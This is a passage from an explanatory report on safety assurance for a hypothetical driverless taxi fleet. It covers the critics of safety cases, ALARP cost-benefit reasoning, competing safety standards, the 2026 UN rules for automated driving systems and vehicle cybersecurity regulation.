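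MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* presents the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the Nimrod accident. Haddon-Cave lists the Nimrod safety case as one of seven factors, along with poor design and an ageing fleet, and agrees that safety cases had given people a false sense of security. But he recommends keeping them and calls them "invaluable" when people use them properly. The danger came from the fuel and the hot pipes, and a good safety case could have revealed it. The Nimrod case instead reassured the people who might otherwise have looked for it.

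### Do assurance cases reduce accidents?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has a more general objection. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) treats a safety case as an argument for why a system is safe. People asked to write such an argument tend to look for evidence that supports it and overlook evidence against it. This confirmation bias is the first problem that *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists in its summary of her work. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports that researchers have found it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to write a case free of this bias.

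Supporters mostly accept that the bias exists, but reply that someone else must challenge the writers. Wilkinson explains that the British and Australian offshore systems rely on a skilled regulator to do this. Assurance 2.0 makes the search for defeaters part of the method. These remedies are good if the challenger is independent and has enough time. A developer who writes both the case and its defeaters may choose only defeaters that are easy to refute.

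Leveson also wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson objects that she gave no source and that North Sea figures do not support her. But the figures he cites can't show what the safety case rules changed, because they begin in the late 1990s, several years after the rules took effect. Wilkinson also helped to design both offshore systems, so he is not a neutral judge.

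They also disagree about what to compare. Leveson pointed to American nuclear submarines, whose safety programme has no safety cases. Wilkinson answers that fixed rules can work for submarines because one organisation runs a few similar classes, whereas offshore platforms are nearly all different. By that reasoning, 1,000 identical taxis under one operator are more like the submarines. But the taxis' software changes every few weeks, and rules written for one release may miss the hazards of the next. Fixed rules probably suit parts that seldom change, such as the brake hardware, better than the driving software.

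Wilkinson's best evidence is a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra on the perceived benefits of the British system. It found good support for the view that writing safety cases had improved how companies identified and controlled hazards. Some had never before examined their operations so systematically. Views on safety culture were more mixed, and some companies questioned whether the benefits justified the cost. These findings are about people's opinions of the system and don't show that it prevented accidents.

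Habli and colleagues work at York, where much of the safety case method originated, yet they consider the evidence for its value poor. The main study of its effectiveness relied on interviews and on literature with little systematic testing, and they describe reports of successful projects as "little more than detailed anecdotes". They add that most other safety activities also lack good evidence, because major accidents are rare and no company will pay to develop the same system twice, once with a safety case and once without.

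They propose studying how cases change what engineers do, since that is easier to observe than accidents that did not happen. The taxi company could do this on a small scale by checking whether writing the case for claim (a) led its engineers to change the taxis, for example by removing a route to the brakes or adding a physical key. If the case ran to 300 pages and changed no car or procedure, either the taxis were already well protected or the company has repeated the mistake made with the Nimrod.

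### Cases written or reviewed by machines

Software already writes parts of some assurance cases. The tools that support Assurance 2.0 can assemble an argument from a library of templates. Bloomfield and Rushby also took part in experiments where language models such as ChatGPT rewrote each claim as an object, a property and an environment, so that another program could analyse its meaning. For example, "the brake controller rejects unsigned messages in normal operation" would become an object (the brake controller), a property (rejects unsigned messages) and an environment (normal operation). A program could then detect whether the evidence concerned a different controller.

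A language model could also draft the whole document, which would save a lot of work. But Habli and colleagues suggest that safety cases may work partly by making engineers understand their system better, which might not happen if software did the writing. The Nimrod safety case failed partly because the people who knew the aircraft were not involved, and a company that lets a model write its case could repeat that failure.

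Using a model to look for defeaters is less risky. If it suggests 50 and only five are useful, the engineers lose some time but learn about five weaknesses. If it finds none, that is weak evidence that the case is sound, just as a failed attack is weak evidence that a taxi is secure. The company could test the model by planting 20 faults, such as a missing hazard or a proof for the wrong release, in a copy of the case and counting how many it finds. People should choose the faults, because a model may overlook the kinds of mistake it makes when writing.

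## "As low as reasonably practicable": deciding when enough has been done

The taxi company could always spend more on protection, however good its assurance case. Claim (c), that the remaining risk of attack is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), means that the company need not spend more. British law has applied this test to risks at work for decades, and its meaning comes from a court case about a coal mine.

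### From a coal mine to a general duty

In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a widow sued the public body that ran Britain's coal mines over an unsafe underground road. A 1911 Act required mine owners to secure the roof and sides of every underground road. An owner who had failed to do so could escape liability only by proving that securing them was not "reasonably practicable", according to CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a legal charity's note on the case.

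Lord Justice Asquith held that "reasonably practicable" was narrower than "physically possible". The owner had to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and could refuse a measure only if the sacrifice was grossly out of proportion to the risk. Lord Justice Tucker added that the greater the risk, the less the cost should count.

The *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* made this a general duty. According to SHP (2023), a magazine for safety professionals, employers must protect both their employees and third parties "so far as is reasonably practicable". For a taxi company, third parties would include passengers and pedestrians. But Zenzic (2022), a British organisation for self-driving vehicles, notes that regulators had not in practice enforced the duty against the designers of road vehicles, and that the approval rules for vehicle cybersecurity did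 not mention ALARP. The company may therefore have to apply ALARP to its own decisions, even if no regulator requires it.

The Act's phrase, often shortened to SFAIRP, describes a duty, while ALARP describes the level of risk that remains once that duty has been met. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's main regulator of safety at work, applies the same tests to both, but says lawyers must use whichever term appears in the relevant legislation. "As safe as reasonably practicable" uses the same idea to describe the system itself. It is the easiest of the three to misread, because "safe" may suggest that no risk remains.

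Under section 40 of the Act, a defendant must prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable. In 1975 a member of parliament asked the government to move the burden of proof to the prosecution. The minister, Harold Walker, refused, arguing that defendants should already have considered what was practicable as part of their duty (Hansard, 18 February 1975). According to a note in *Commission v United Kingdom (Social Policy)*, the House of Lords held in 2008 that prosecutors need only make an initial case that the employer did not achieve the result the Act requires. Once prosecutors had made that case after a fatal attack, the taxi company would have to explain why it had not done more.

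### The European challenge

The European Commission thought the British test was too lenient. A 1989 European directive required employers to ensure workers' safety "in every aspect related to the work" and did not mention reasonable practicability. It let countries excuse employers for unforeseeable events beyond their control, and for exceptional events that nobody could have avoided even with all due care. The Commission argued that the directive ruled out a defence based on cost, even when the cost was grossly disproportionate to the risk.

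On 14 June 2007 the European Court of Justice dismissed the case. It held that the directive did not require no-fault liability, meaning liability for every injury however careful the employer had been. Stewart (2007), in *The Oracle has spoken*, interprets the judgment to mean that employers must take particular preventive steps but need not guarantee a result. He thinks it leaves open how courts should read "reasonably practicable" in later British regulations based on European law. Ireland had avoided the dispute by keeping the phrase but redefining it to fit the directive.

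The ruling let Britain keep its test but did not establish that the test makes work safer. HSE's *European Court supports UK safety laws* (2007) cites 1.1 deaths a year per 100,000 British workers, against a European average of 2.5. Countries also differ in other ways, including the kinds of work people do, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap is due to the law.

### Three bands of risk

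ALARP sets no maximum risk, so a very dangerous activity can pass the test if every further precaution costs far too much. HSE therefore also uses risk limits, which it developed after a public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station and first published in 1988. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) extended the approach to other industries and divided risks into three bands.

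| Band | Yearly chance of death for one person | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | The activity must change or stop, apart from exceptional cases |
| Tolerable | Between those limits and 1 in a million | People accept the risk for its benefits if it is ALARP and someone reviews it |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Regulators usually leave it alone |

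HSE calls these figures guidelines, and says the upper limits "rarely bite" because most industries do much better. Ordinary road travel is in the middle band. Highways Magazine reports 1,538 road deaths in Great Britain in 2025. In a population of about 68 million, that is a yearly risk of roughly 1 in 44,000.

*Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, published in October 2025 by Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, explains that the risk bands are separate from the legal duty. The bands help the regulator decide where to direct its attention. A risk in the tolerable band is not necessarily ALARP, and the duty does not end at 1 in a million, though people often assume otherwise. The operator of a broadly acceptable plant still breaks the law if it leaves out a cheap and useful precaution.

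Individual risk can also be a misleading measure of an attack. Suppose the taxis serve a city of a million people, and each year there is a 1 per cent chance of an attack that kills ten residents. The average resident's yearly risk of dying in an attack is 1 in 10 million, well inside the lowest band. HSE also has a limit for disasters, and treats an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years.

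If that limit is inversely proportional to the number of deaths, an event that kills ten people should happen no more than once in 1,000 years, and the attack would be ten times too frequent. This is only an analogy, because HSE designed the limit for large industrial sites and warns that it may not suit other risks. But it suggests that the company should not rely on the risk to an average resident.

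### Weighing cost against risk

To apply the Edwards test with numbers, engineers divide the cost of a measure by the value of the harm it would prevent. If the result is above a threshold called the *disproportion factor*, they consider the cost grossly disproportionate. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would use a factor of 1.

No court has said what the factor should be, and HSE has no formula for it. Inspectors start from figures that HSE suggested at the Sizewell B inquiry in the 1980s: up to 3 for risks to workers, about 2 for low risks to the public and about 10 for high ones. NERA Economic Consulting's *Economic impact of ONR regulation* recommended that the nuclear regulator refine its guidance on gross disproportion. The regulator's 2025 guide still relies on the Sizewell B figures and case-by-case judgement.

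HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives an example. An explosion at a chemical plant would kill 20 people and injure 340. Engineers expect one such explosion every 100,000 years, and the plant will run for another 25. Multiplying the monetary value of the harm by its probability over those 25 years gives a benefit of £9,283 for removing the risk altogether. If the company must spend up to 10 times the benefit, it might have to spend up to about £93,000. The sum is small because the disaster is so unlikely.

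HSE also limits what a company can count as a cost. The company may include installation, maintenance and lost business, but must subtract any savings from the measure. It can't use a lack of money as a reason to reject the measure, because HSE holds rich and poor companies to the same standard. It also can't base the cost on a luxury version of the measure.

Most decisions don't need this arithmetic, because common hazards already have established controls. HSE and the nuclear regulator call these controls *relevant good practice*. Its main sources are approved codes of practice, regulators' guidance and published standards. Good practice doesn't have to be the best available, and a practice isn't necessarily good because a whole industry follows it. A company may choose another method if it protects people equally well, but HSE does not let a company use a cost-benefit analysis to avoid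 good practice.

### A gateway for the taxi fleet

Suppose the taxi company moves to Britain and considers fitting a gateway, a small computer that sits between a taxi's outside connections and its brakes and lets through only permitted messages. Fitting one to each of the 1,000 taxis would cost £2 million. The fleet will run for five more years. A successful attack would kill ten people, and the gateway would prevent it.

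The company also needs a value for each prevented death. This example uses an illustrative £2.4 million, but a real company should take the current official figure from the *TAG data book*, the government's set of values for judging transport projects. Such figures come mainly from what people would pay for a small reduction in their own risk, and are not the price of a particular person's life. If 100,000 people would each pay £24 to lower their chance of death by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay £2.4 million to prevent one death on average. The official figure also includes lost output and medical costs. TRL's *Improving Our Understanding of Cost of Injuries on the Road* points out that the methods behind it date from the 1990s.

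The benefit is the value of ten lives, £24 million, multiplied by the chance of an attack over five years.

| Yearly chance of attack | Deaths prevented, on average | Benefit | Cost divided by benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5 | £1.2 million | 1.7 |
| 0.1% | 0.05 | £120,000 | 17 |
| 0.01% | 0.005 | £12,000 | 167 |

At 1 per cent, the gateway costs more than the harm it prevents, but not grossly more, even if the threshold is only twice the harm, so the company must fit it. At 0.01 per cent, the cost is far above even a threshold of ten times the harm, and by this calculation the company may refuse.

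With a factor of 2, the decision changes when the yearly chance of an attack is 0.83 per cent, or one attack in 120 years. With a factor of 10, it changes at 0.17 per cent, or one in 600 years. HSE believes the judgement should reflect society's greater aversion to many deaths at once, so the company would struggle to defend a factor as low as 2.

The other figures matter less than the chance of attack, where the difference between 1 per cent and 0.01 per cent changes the result a hundredfold. HSE's checklist still gives the 2003 value of a prevented death, £1,336,800, and using it would raise the first ratio from 1.7 to 3.0. A gateway that stopped only half of all attacks would double the ratio. Counting injuries would lower it, since they made up 28 per cent of the benefit in the chemical plant example.

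The gateway may also create a new risk, for example by blocking a genuine command to stop. HSE treats such hazards separately. The company must reduce this risk as far as is reasonably practicable too, and should leave the gateway out if the remaining danger from blocked commands would exceed the danger from attacks.

### When nobody can measure the probability

The chemical engineers can use records of leaks and failed valves. The taxi company has no comparable data, and its five quiet years are little evidence of how likely an attack is. A code of practice from Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET) acknowledges that reasonably practicable risk reduction "is not easily defined for cyber security". A company that wanted to avoid paying for the gateway could assume a low probability of attack.

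The company can start from the probability at which the decision changes. With a factor of 10, it would have to argue that a fatal attack on its fleet will happen less than once in 600 years to justify refusing. It bears the burden of proof, and probably nobody could support such a claim about attackers whose tools improve every year. The company can therefore see that its case for refusing is weak without knowing the true probability.

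HSE's advice on uncertain figures leads to the same conclusion. If some inputs may be wrong by a factor of three or more, HSE would not be convinced by a ratio of cost to benefit that exceeds the disproportion factor by less than the possible error. At a 0.01 per cent chance of attack, the ratio of 167 is about 17 times a disproportion factor of 10, but the estimated chance of attack could easily be wrong by a factor of 100.

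If the company must always use the highest probability that nobody can rule out, it may have to buy every protective device on the market. It therefore needs other ways to decide which attacks to take seriously, and engineers use three.

Engineers can rate how difficult an attack is instead of how likely it is. ISO/SAE 21434, the international standard for vehicle cybersecurity, offers several methods, including one that scores the time, expertise, knowledge of the design, access and equipment an attacker would need. An attack that takes two experts several months gets a lower feasibility rating than one that someone with no training could copy from a website. Engineers combine this rating with the severity of the harm to decide which weaknesses to fix first.

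An advantage of such ratings is that people can check them against what testers managed to do. But a difficult attack can still be likely, since a hostile state may have both the experts and a motive. A rating can also change suddenly. The first attack on the Jeep took months of research, but someone repeating it from the researchers' notes would have needed much less time. And because a rating of "low" isn't a number, nobody can multiply it by £24 million to work out whether a cost is grossly disproportionate.

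HSE expects companies to adopt authoritative good practice as a minimum, whatever the estimated risk. If published guidance for carmakers includes putting a gateway between outside connections and the brakes, a carmaker should fit one whether the chance of attack is 1 per cent or 0.01 per cent. The decision therefore doesn't depend on the probability of attack, which is unknown. The amount of such guidance is growing. For example, NPSA has helped to publish a code of practice for railways that covers cyber, physical and personnel security together.

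For new technology, however, both regulators treat good practice as only a starting point. Guidance written for private cars won't cover a control room that can send commands to 1,000 taxis, so a company that followed it fully could still miss the most dangerous route into its fleet.

HSE uses worst-case reasoning when there is too little evidence for ordinary risk assessment. It builds credible scenarios and assumes that they happen. The greater the uncertainty, the closer the scenario is to the worst possible. Similarly, HSE may assume that a chemical suspected of causing cancer does cause it, and control it strictly. The taxi company could assume that an intruder has already taken over the control room, and ask how many people would die and what would limit the number.

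If the company treats the attack as certain, the gateway's benefit is £24 million, which easily justifies its £2 million cost. But the same assumption would justify almost any other measure too, at a cost of up to £240 million with a factor of 10. Worst-case reasoning is therefore much better for finding measures than for deciding when to stop adding them.

It is also useful for choosing between measures, because the probability of the attack cancels out of the comparison. Suppose that for £2 million the company could either fit the gateway, which would save all ten people, or change the software so that no command can stop more than 50 taxis at once, which would save seven. The gateway is the better choice whether the attack comes once in ten years or once in 10,000. The company needs the probability only to decide whether to spend the £2 million.

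### Known risks, cheap measures and old decisions

One moral objection to ALARP is that it allows a company to leave people exposed to a danger it knows about. If the company decides against the gateway and ten people die, there will be a record in its files that it considered saving them and chose not to. That is uncomfortable, but a company that never did the calculation would have left the same people in danger without knowing it, and no company can remove every known risk from a fleet of taxis without taking them off the road.

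The objection is stronger when the people at risk aren't the ones who benefit. A pedestrian gains little from the money the company saves on a gateway. HSE's bands partly address this, since the upper limit is ten times stricter for the public than for workers. The factor is also higher when the risk to the public is high, but the calculation doesn't give the pedestrian a say in the decision.

When several options pass the test, HSE requires the company to choose the one that leaves the least risk, even if another is much cheaper and nearly as good. This rule addresses a concern critics may have, that weighing costs leads companies to choose the cheapest measure.

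The company might still get around this rule. Suppose that, at a 1 per cent chance of attack, a £200,000 message filter would remove 60 per cent of the risk and a slightly less effective gateway, still costing £2 million, would remove 90 per cent. Compared with today's taxis, the gateway costs 1.9 times its benefit, so with a factor of 2 the company must fit it. But if the company quietly fits the filter first, the gateway removes only a further 30 per cent of the original risk and costs 5.6 times its benefit, so the company may refuse it. HSE wants companies to compare every option with the present situation, but this prevents the problem only if an inspector sees all the options before the company installs the first.

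A short remaining life can have a similar effect. If the fleet had only one year left to run, the original gateway would bring £240,000 of benefit and cost more than eight times that. A company can therefore delay a necessary measure until it is no longer reasonably practicable. The nuclear regulator may accept a short remaining life as a reason not to improve an old plant, but only if the operator has irrevocably fixed the closing date, usually no more than ten years ahead. It also expects the plant's risk to stay below the unacceptable band.

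ALARP decisions can also go out of date. The legal duty is ongoing, and both regulators expect companies to review their decisions as knowledge and technology change. NCC Group's *Goal-Based Regulation*, an essay by a security consultant, says companies often write a safety case to get approval and then neglect it.

A published attack on a similar taxi could put the gateway decision out of date within a week, because a 0.01 per cent chance would then be hard to defend. The company should therefore record, with its decision, the probability at which it would change its mind. Even then, fitting the gateway would take months. Including a gateway in a new design costs much less than adding one later, so a company designing a new taxi may have to fit one even when the owner of an old fleet doesn't.

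### Other standards for the same fleet

Three standards besides ALARP are common in discussions of how safe is safe enough for driverless cars, and they can lead to different decisions about the same gateway.

British legislation on self-driving vehicles compares them with a *careful and competent human driver*. This is stricter than comparing them with the average driver, and a court or investigator can apply it to a single event. When a Waymo hit a child in Santa Monica, one could ask whether a careful driver would have been doing 17 mph past parked cars near a school.

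NCC Group advised the British government against making a comparison with human drivers the main test, arguing that a car could be safer on average and still make catastrophic mistakes that no competent person would make. This is a good objection to comparing averages, but a weaker one when investigators judge each event against what a competent driver would do. That test would catch a mistake like the Cruise car's dragging of a pedestrian along the road. The comparison is of little help in deciding about the gateway, because nobody can stop 1,000 human drivers with one message, and so human driving gives no benchmark for how much protection a fleet needs.

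Car engineers usually define safety as the *absence of unreasonable risk*, meaning that no risk remains that society would find morally unacceptable in the circumstances. This lets an assessor reject a taxi for a dangerous pattern of behaviour without calculating anything. It also sets a threshold, whereas ALARP is a duty to keep improving. If a change of software settings gave the same protection as the gateway for £15,000, the cost would be only 1.25 times the benefit even at a 0.01 per cent chance of attack, so ALARP would require the company to make the change. Under the other standard, the company could argue that the risk was already reasonable.

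The third standard is a *net reduction in deaths*, also called a positive risk balance. A German ethics commission proposed in 2017 that governments license automated driving only if it was expected to cause less harm than human driving. The standard is simple and popular with the industry, but it allows a surprisingly large risk of attack.

Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, cite one death per 192 million miles in the United Kingdom. At that rate, human drivers would cause 0.26 deaths a year over the fleet's 50 million miles. Suppose the taxis cause half as many, 0.13, when nobody attacks them. A 1 per cent yearly chance of an attack that kills ten adds 0.10, for a total of 0.23. This is fewer deaths than human drivers would cause, so the fleet passes without the gateway. It would fail only if the chance of attack were above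 1.3 per cent. Against the American rate of one death per 74 million miles, it could pass with a chance of attack above 5 per cent.

| Standard | Gateway at a 1% yearly chance of attack | Gateway at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| ALARP | Required | Required only if it is good practice, or if the company can't defend the 0.01% |
| Careful and competent driver | No clear answer | No clear answer |
| Absence of unreasonable risk | Probably required | A matter of judgement |
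| Net reduction in deaths | Not required | Not required |

Koopman and Widen think a net reduction in deaths is necessary but not sufficient, because the total doesn't show who dies or why. They imagine a fleet that halves road deaths, but whose only victims are children getting on or off school buses. They also cite another researcher's example of a vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. Most people would probably object to both, although each saves hundreds of lives.

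A net figure can also make the driving software look safer than it is. Suppose a new car is 10 per cent safer than average only because it has automatic emergency braking, and would be safer still with a person driving. Koopman and Widen call this a "risk subsidy", because the emergency braking compensates for the software's worse driving. They cite a study in which early users of one automation feature had an estimated 11 per cent more crashes with it on than with it off.

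Simon Burton, an engineer at Bosch, gives another example in the University of York's *How safe is safe enough?* (2020). A car that often fails to recognise construction workers may still have an excellent average safety record, because it rarely meets any. Burton argues that engineers have a duty to remove avoidable risks whatever the overall statistics. ALARP rests on the same reasoning, so the company must pay for better training data if that would fix the fault at a reasonable cost.

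### The argument for deploying early

Supporters of a net reduction often add that more people will die if we wait for better cars. A RAND report of 2017 popularised the view that driverless cars should go into service once they are even 10 per cent safer than human drivers. If such cars replaced every human driver in Great Britain, they would prevent about 150 deaths a year, or about 750 over a five-year wait for something better. A bolder argument is that more deaths at first are acceptable because the cars will learn from experience and save many more people later.

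This is a serious argument, since human drivers kill people every day and delay does nothing to stop them. But a company can't know that its cars are 10 per cent safer, because showing an improvement that small at the British death rate would take about 47 billion miles by Kalra and Paddock's formula. The benefit is also tiny while fleets are small. If the taxi company's 1,000 cars were 10 per cent safer, they would prevent about one death in 38 years. Nearly all of the promised saving of 150 lives a year depends on millions of cars that don't exist yet.

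The bolder version also exposes today's road users to danger for the benefit of future ones, which Koopman and Widen call ethically controversial. They point to the fatal Uber test in 2018 as a warning about hurried development. They also cite a survey suggesting that people might tolerate driverless cars four or five times as safe as human drivers, but would broadly accept them only if they were about 100 times as safe. If an early fleet causes shocking deaths, public anger could delay the technology by more time than the early start gained.

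The risk of attack also weakens the argument when the fleet is large. If every car in the country ran similar software, an attack once every ten years that killed 1,500 people would cancel the benefit of a 10 per cent improvement. A small fleet could not cause a disaster of that size. Early deployment on a few streets is therefore easier to justify than rapid growth, especially if the company uses it to collect evidence.

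Suppose the taxis are ready now but the gateway will take another three months. If the fleet would halve the death rate, waiting for the gateway would lead to about 0.03 expected deaths. At a 1 per cent yearly chance of attack, never fitting the gateway would lead to 0.5 expected deaths over five years. Launching now and fitting it three months later would lead to 0.025, slightly fewer than waiting. So the company can make a reasonable case for an early launch if it has a firm date for the gateway and keeps to it. If the date slips by a year, the expected deaths from attack rise to about 0.125, roughly four times the number from waiting the original three months.

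## How regulators and developers use arguments, trials and monitoring

On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle standards adopted the first worldwide rules for self-driving vehicles. A manufacturer will need a safety case, three kinds of test and a system for monitoring its vehicles in use. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group had told the forum in March that the rules rely more on management, argument and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks.

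### Two instruments and their dates

The forum adopted two texts with a shared technical basis. UN Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 treaty. Most of the treaty's members, such as Japan and the EU countries, approve each type of vehicle before it goes on sale and recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 falls under a 1998 treaty that also includes the United States, China and Canada. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's overview, describes global technical regulations as non-binding templates that each country can choose whether to turn into law.

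Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The official notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the treaty's members six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation takes effect when that period ends, around 30 January 2027. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, UN News had expected it to take effect in roughly a month. The technical regulation has existed since the June vote but binds nobody by itself. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), a country that decides it can't adopt the text is expected to explain why in writing.

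Official guidance on both texts will probably arrive later still. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) gives March 2027 as a possible adoption date for the guidance, so the first applicants may have to interpret the rules without it. China has its own mandatory standard, published on 30 July 2026, which applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later (GlobalAutoRegs).

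### What the safety case must contain

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, reviewed the January draft of the technical regulation section by section. It describes the safety case as having three parts: a description of the system, a safety concept, and an argument made up of claims, arguments and evidence. The description has to include the operating domain. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists the elements of this domain, including geographic limits, road types, speed limits, weather, lighting and other road users.

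The top claim combines two standards from the previous section, that the vehicle must be free from unreasonable risk and that it must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Draft guidance leaves each manufacturer to explain how it applies the second standard, and does not presume that any approach is better than another (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*). Two companies could therefore compare their vehicles with different imaginary drivers. For the collision with a child in Santa Monica, Waymo assumed a driver already travelling at 17 mph. Another company might assume a driver who had slowed down before reaching the parked cars, and the same collision would then count against the software.

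Some of the requirements sound absolute. Sidley quotes one from the draft: "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". Like the taxi company's claim that no outsider can command the brakes, this says that something will never happen, which no number of trial miles can establish. The theorem about safe following distances comes closer to establishing it, under its assumptions about other drivers. Carmakers call the requirement unachievable, because sensors get blocked and other people behave unpredictably. They want the rule to say "unreasonable risk" instead. That would suit the approval of a whole fleet, but the absolute wording is easier to apply when an investigator is judging a single crash.

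The draft also says that after a collision the vehicle should remain stationary unless a "road safety agent" directs it to move. If the Cruise car in San Francisco had followed this rule, it would not have dragged the pedestrian. The carmakers object that in many places help is slow to arrive. This is a reasonable objection, because a taxi may be hit on a level crossing and be in danger if it stays there. Designing software around the Cruise accident alone could therefore create a different hazard.

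An independent reviewer must review the safety case, but the draft did not specify whether the reviewer has to come from outside the company. Carmakers would like to use their own staff, with some organisational separation from the people who wrote the case. These reviewers know the product well and can see confidential material, but they may find it hard to delay a launch that their employer has already announced.

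The rules also require the case to cover "reasonably foreseeable" situations without stating how many are enough. Carmakers complain that this creates an infinite test space. A fixed number would not solve this, because a company could reach it with thousands of easy scenarios and leave out hard ones, such as a flooded road. British officials found a more basic fault in Regulation 185, described in a September 2026 paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs. Some of its assessment instructions match no requirement, and some requirements have no assessment instructions, so inspectors might never check a company's claim to meet them.

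### Audits and tests

Besides the case for each vehicle, the manufacturer needs a safety management system, meaning the people, responsibilities and procedures it uses to find risks, control its suppliers and learn from incidents. Sidley reports that the system must cover the vehicle's whole life, with periodic internal and external audits. The carmakers complained that the draft did not say how often audits should happen or whether one country would accept another's audit, and did not clearly set out the auditors' qualifications.

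An auditor can check whether a company has a working procedure for turning incident reports into repairs, but not whether the repaired car will stop for a child. Such audits still matter. At Uber, for example, an auditor could have seen from the supervision records that the company was doing too little to keep its test operators watching the road. An auditor would learn more by tracing ten recent incidents to the software changes that followed than by reading the procedure manual.

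Manufacturers must test in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and the authority assesses whether each test environment is credible. The January draft even asked for the qualifications of individuals who work on the simulation tools. The carmakers would rather have inspectors check whether the simulator's results are reliable. That seems right, because well-qualified engineers can still build a simulator with erratic timing, as the experiments with the self-driving golf cart showed.

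An authority can also run its own confirmatory tests, although the draft leaves this to each country. Suppose it picks 50 of the taxi company's 30,000 simulated scenarios at random, repeats them on a track, and gets the same result every time. The failure-free formula then gives 95 per cent confidence that no more than about 6 per cent of the company's results are wrong. This is an inexpensive way to catch a company that reports its tests carelessly, but it doesn't check for scenarios that the company left out.

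Neither text sets a required number of trial miles or a maximum accident rate. Road miles count only as evidence within the safety case, so the company has to argue that miles driven in one city with one software release support a claim about another city or release.

That argument becomes harder to make when a single AI model does all the driving, from camera images to steering. A Japanese paper on GlobalAutoRegs discusses these "end-to-end" systems, which can respond flexibly to traffic and depend less on detailed maps. People can see little of how such a model reaches a decision, and may struggle to reproduce a failure or trace its cause after an accident. A safety case with separate claims for detecting a pedestrian and deciding to brake no longer matches the parts of the software. Japan proposes to identify the problems before considering amendments. In *First UN Global Regulations on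 Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the motoring federation FIA likewise calls the rules a beginning rather than "the definitive validation of this technology".

### What companies must report after launch

According to Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, the draft has three levels of reporting. Manufacturers must promptly notify the authority of critical occurrences, send details of significant and critical ones soon afterwards, and report periodically on broader trends. Each vehicle also needs a safety data recorder that is protected against tampering.

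Carmakers think the thresholds are too low and would prefer those that NHTSA already uses for crash reports. An injury counts if it needs "medical attention", which they say could include a trip to a pharmacy for a bandage. Damage counts if the car has to be towed, and a driverless car may need towing after a minor knock to a sensor. The complaint about minor cases is fair, but a higher threshold would not help regulators find faults that have not yet hurt anybody, such as Waymo's illegal passes of school buses. Regulators would have to find these in the periodic reports or hear about them from a school district.

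Consumer Reports wants every crash report to state whether the car had left its operating domain, whether something had failed, and whether remote staff were helping. It also wants companies to report their mileage, which would fill the gap in Zoox's record. NHTSA, however, has been moving towards shorter reports. In March 2026, it asked for three more years of crash reporting with streamlined requirements, which it said would focus on the information most critical to safety (NHTSA, 2026).

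Companies can also count dangerous moments that end without a crash. The European Commission tested two indicators of danger on SHRP2, a large American collection of recordings of ordinary drivers that includes 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, and the time left before a collision scored 0.832. A score of 0.883 means the indicator rates a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

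Crashes are so rare that most warnings will be false. Suppose an indicator flags 80 per cent of the stretches of road that end in a crash and 20 per cent of all the others, and one stretch in 10,000 ends in a crash. Then only about one warning in 2,500 comes before a crash. The indicator is more useful for a whole fleet, where a sudden rise in warnings after an update gives the company a reason to investigate within days. But an indicator that works for human drivers may miss software faults, since a driverless taxi can keep a safe distance from the car ahead and still drive past a stopped school bus.

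A fleet that gets new software every four weeks can't wait for a full approval assessment each time. The Netherlands has proposed that authorities approve how a company manages its AI models, including how it changes and checks them, so that updated models would not need approval again. The taxi company would welcome this, but it would mean relying on the company's own judgement of each new version. Waymo's incomplete repair for closed construction lanes shows how that judgement can fail.

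British officials have suggested another addition, on what a vehicle should do when it expects help from remote staff and gets none. San Francisco's power cut in December 2025 had already shown the need for this.

### Cybersecurity under Regulation 155

The taxi company's defences against attackers come mainly under UN Regulation 155, a separate text in force since January 2021. It also begins with management. An authority examines how the manufacturer identifies threats, tests its protective measures and responds to attacks, then issues a certificate that lasts at most three years. This limit suits security because the threat model has to be re-examined when the certificate expires. For each type of vehicle, the manufacturer must then assess the risks, deal with a list of known threats and test whether its defences work. After that, it must report its monitoring results to the authority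 at least once a year.

Because countries recognise one another's approvals, a manufacturer might look for the most lenient authority. Regulation 155 partly addresses this by requiring each authority to upload information about its assessment to a shared database at least 14 days before it grants its first approval. Other authorities then have 14 days to comment. The same applies whenever an authority updates its methods or criteria (GlobalAutoRegs). Other authorities can therefore question the assessor as well as the manufacturer, though 14 days is short for such a technical subject.

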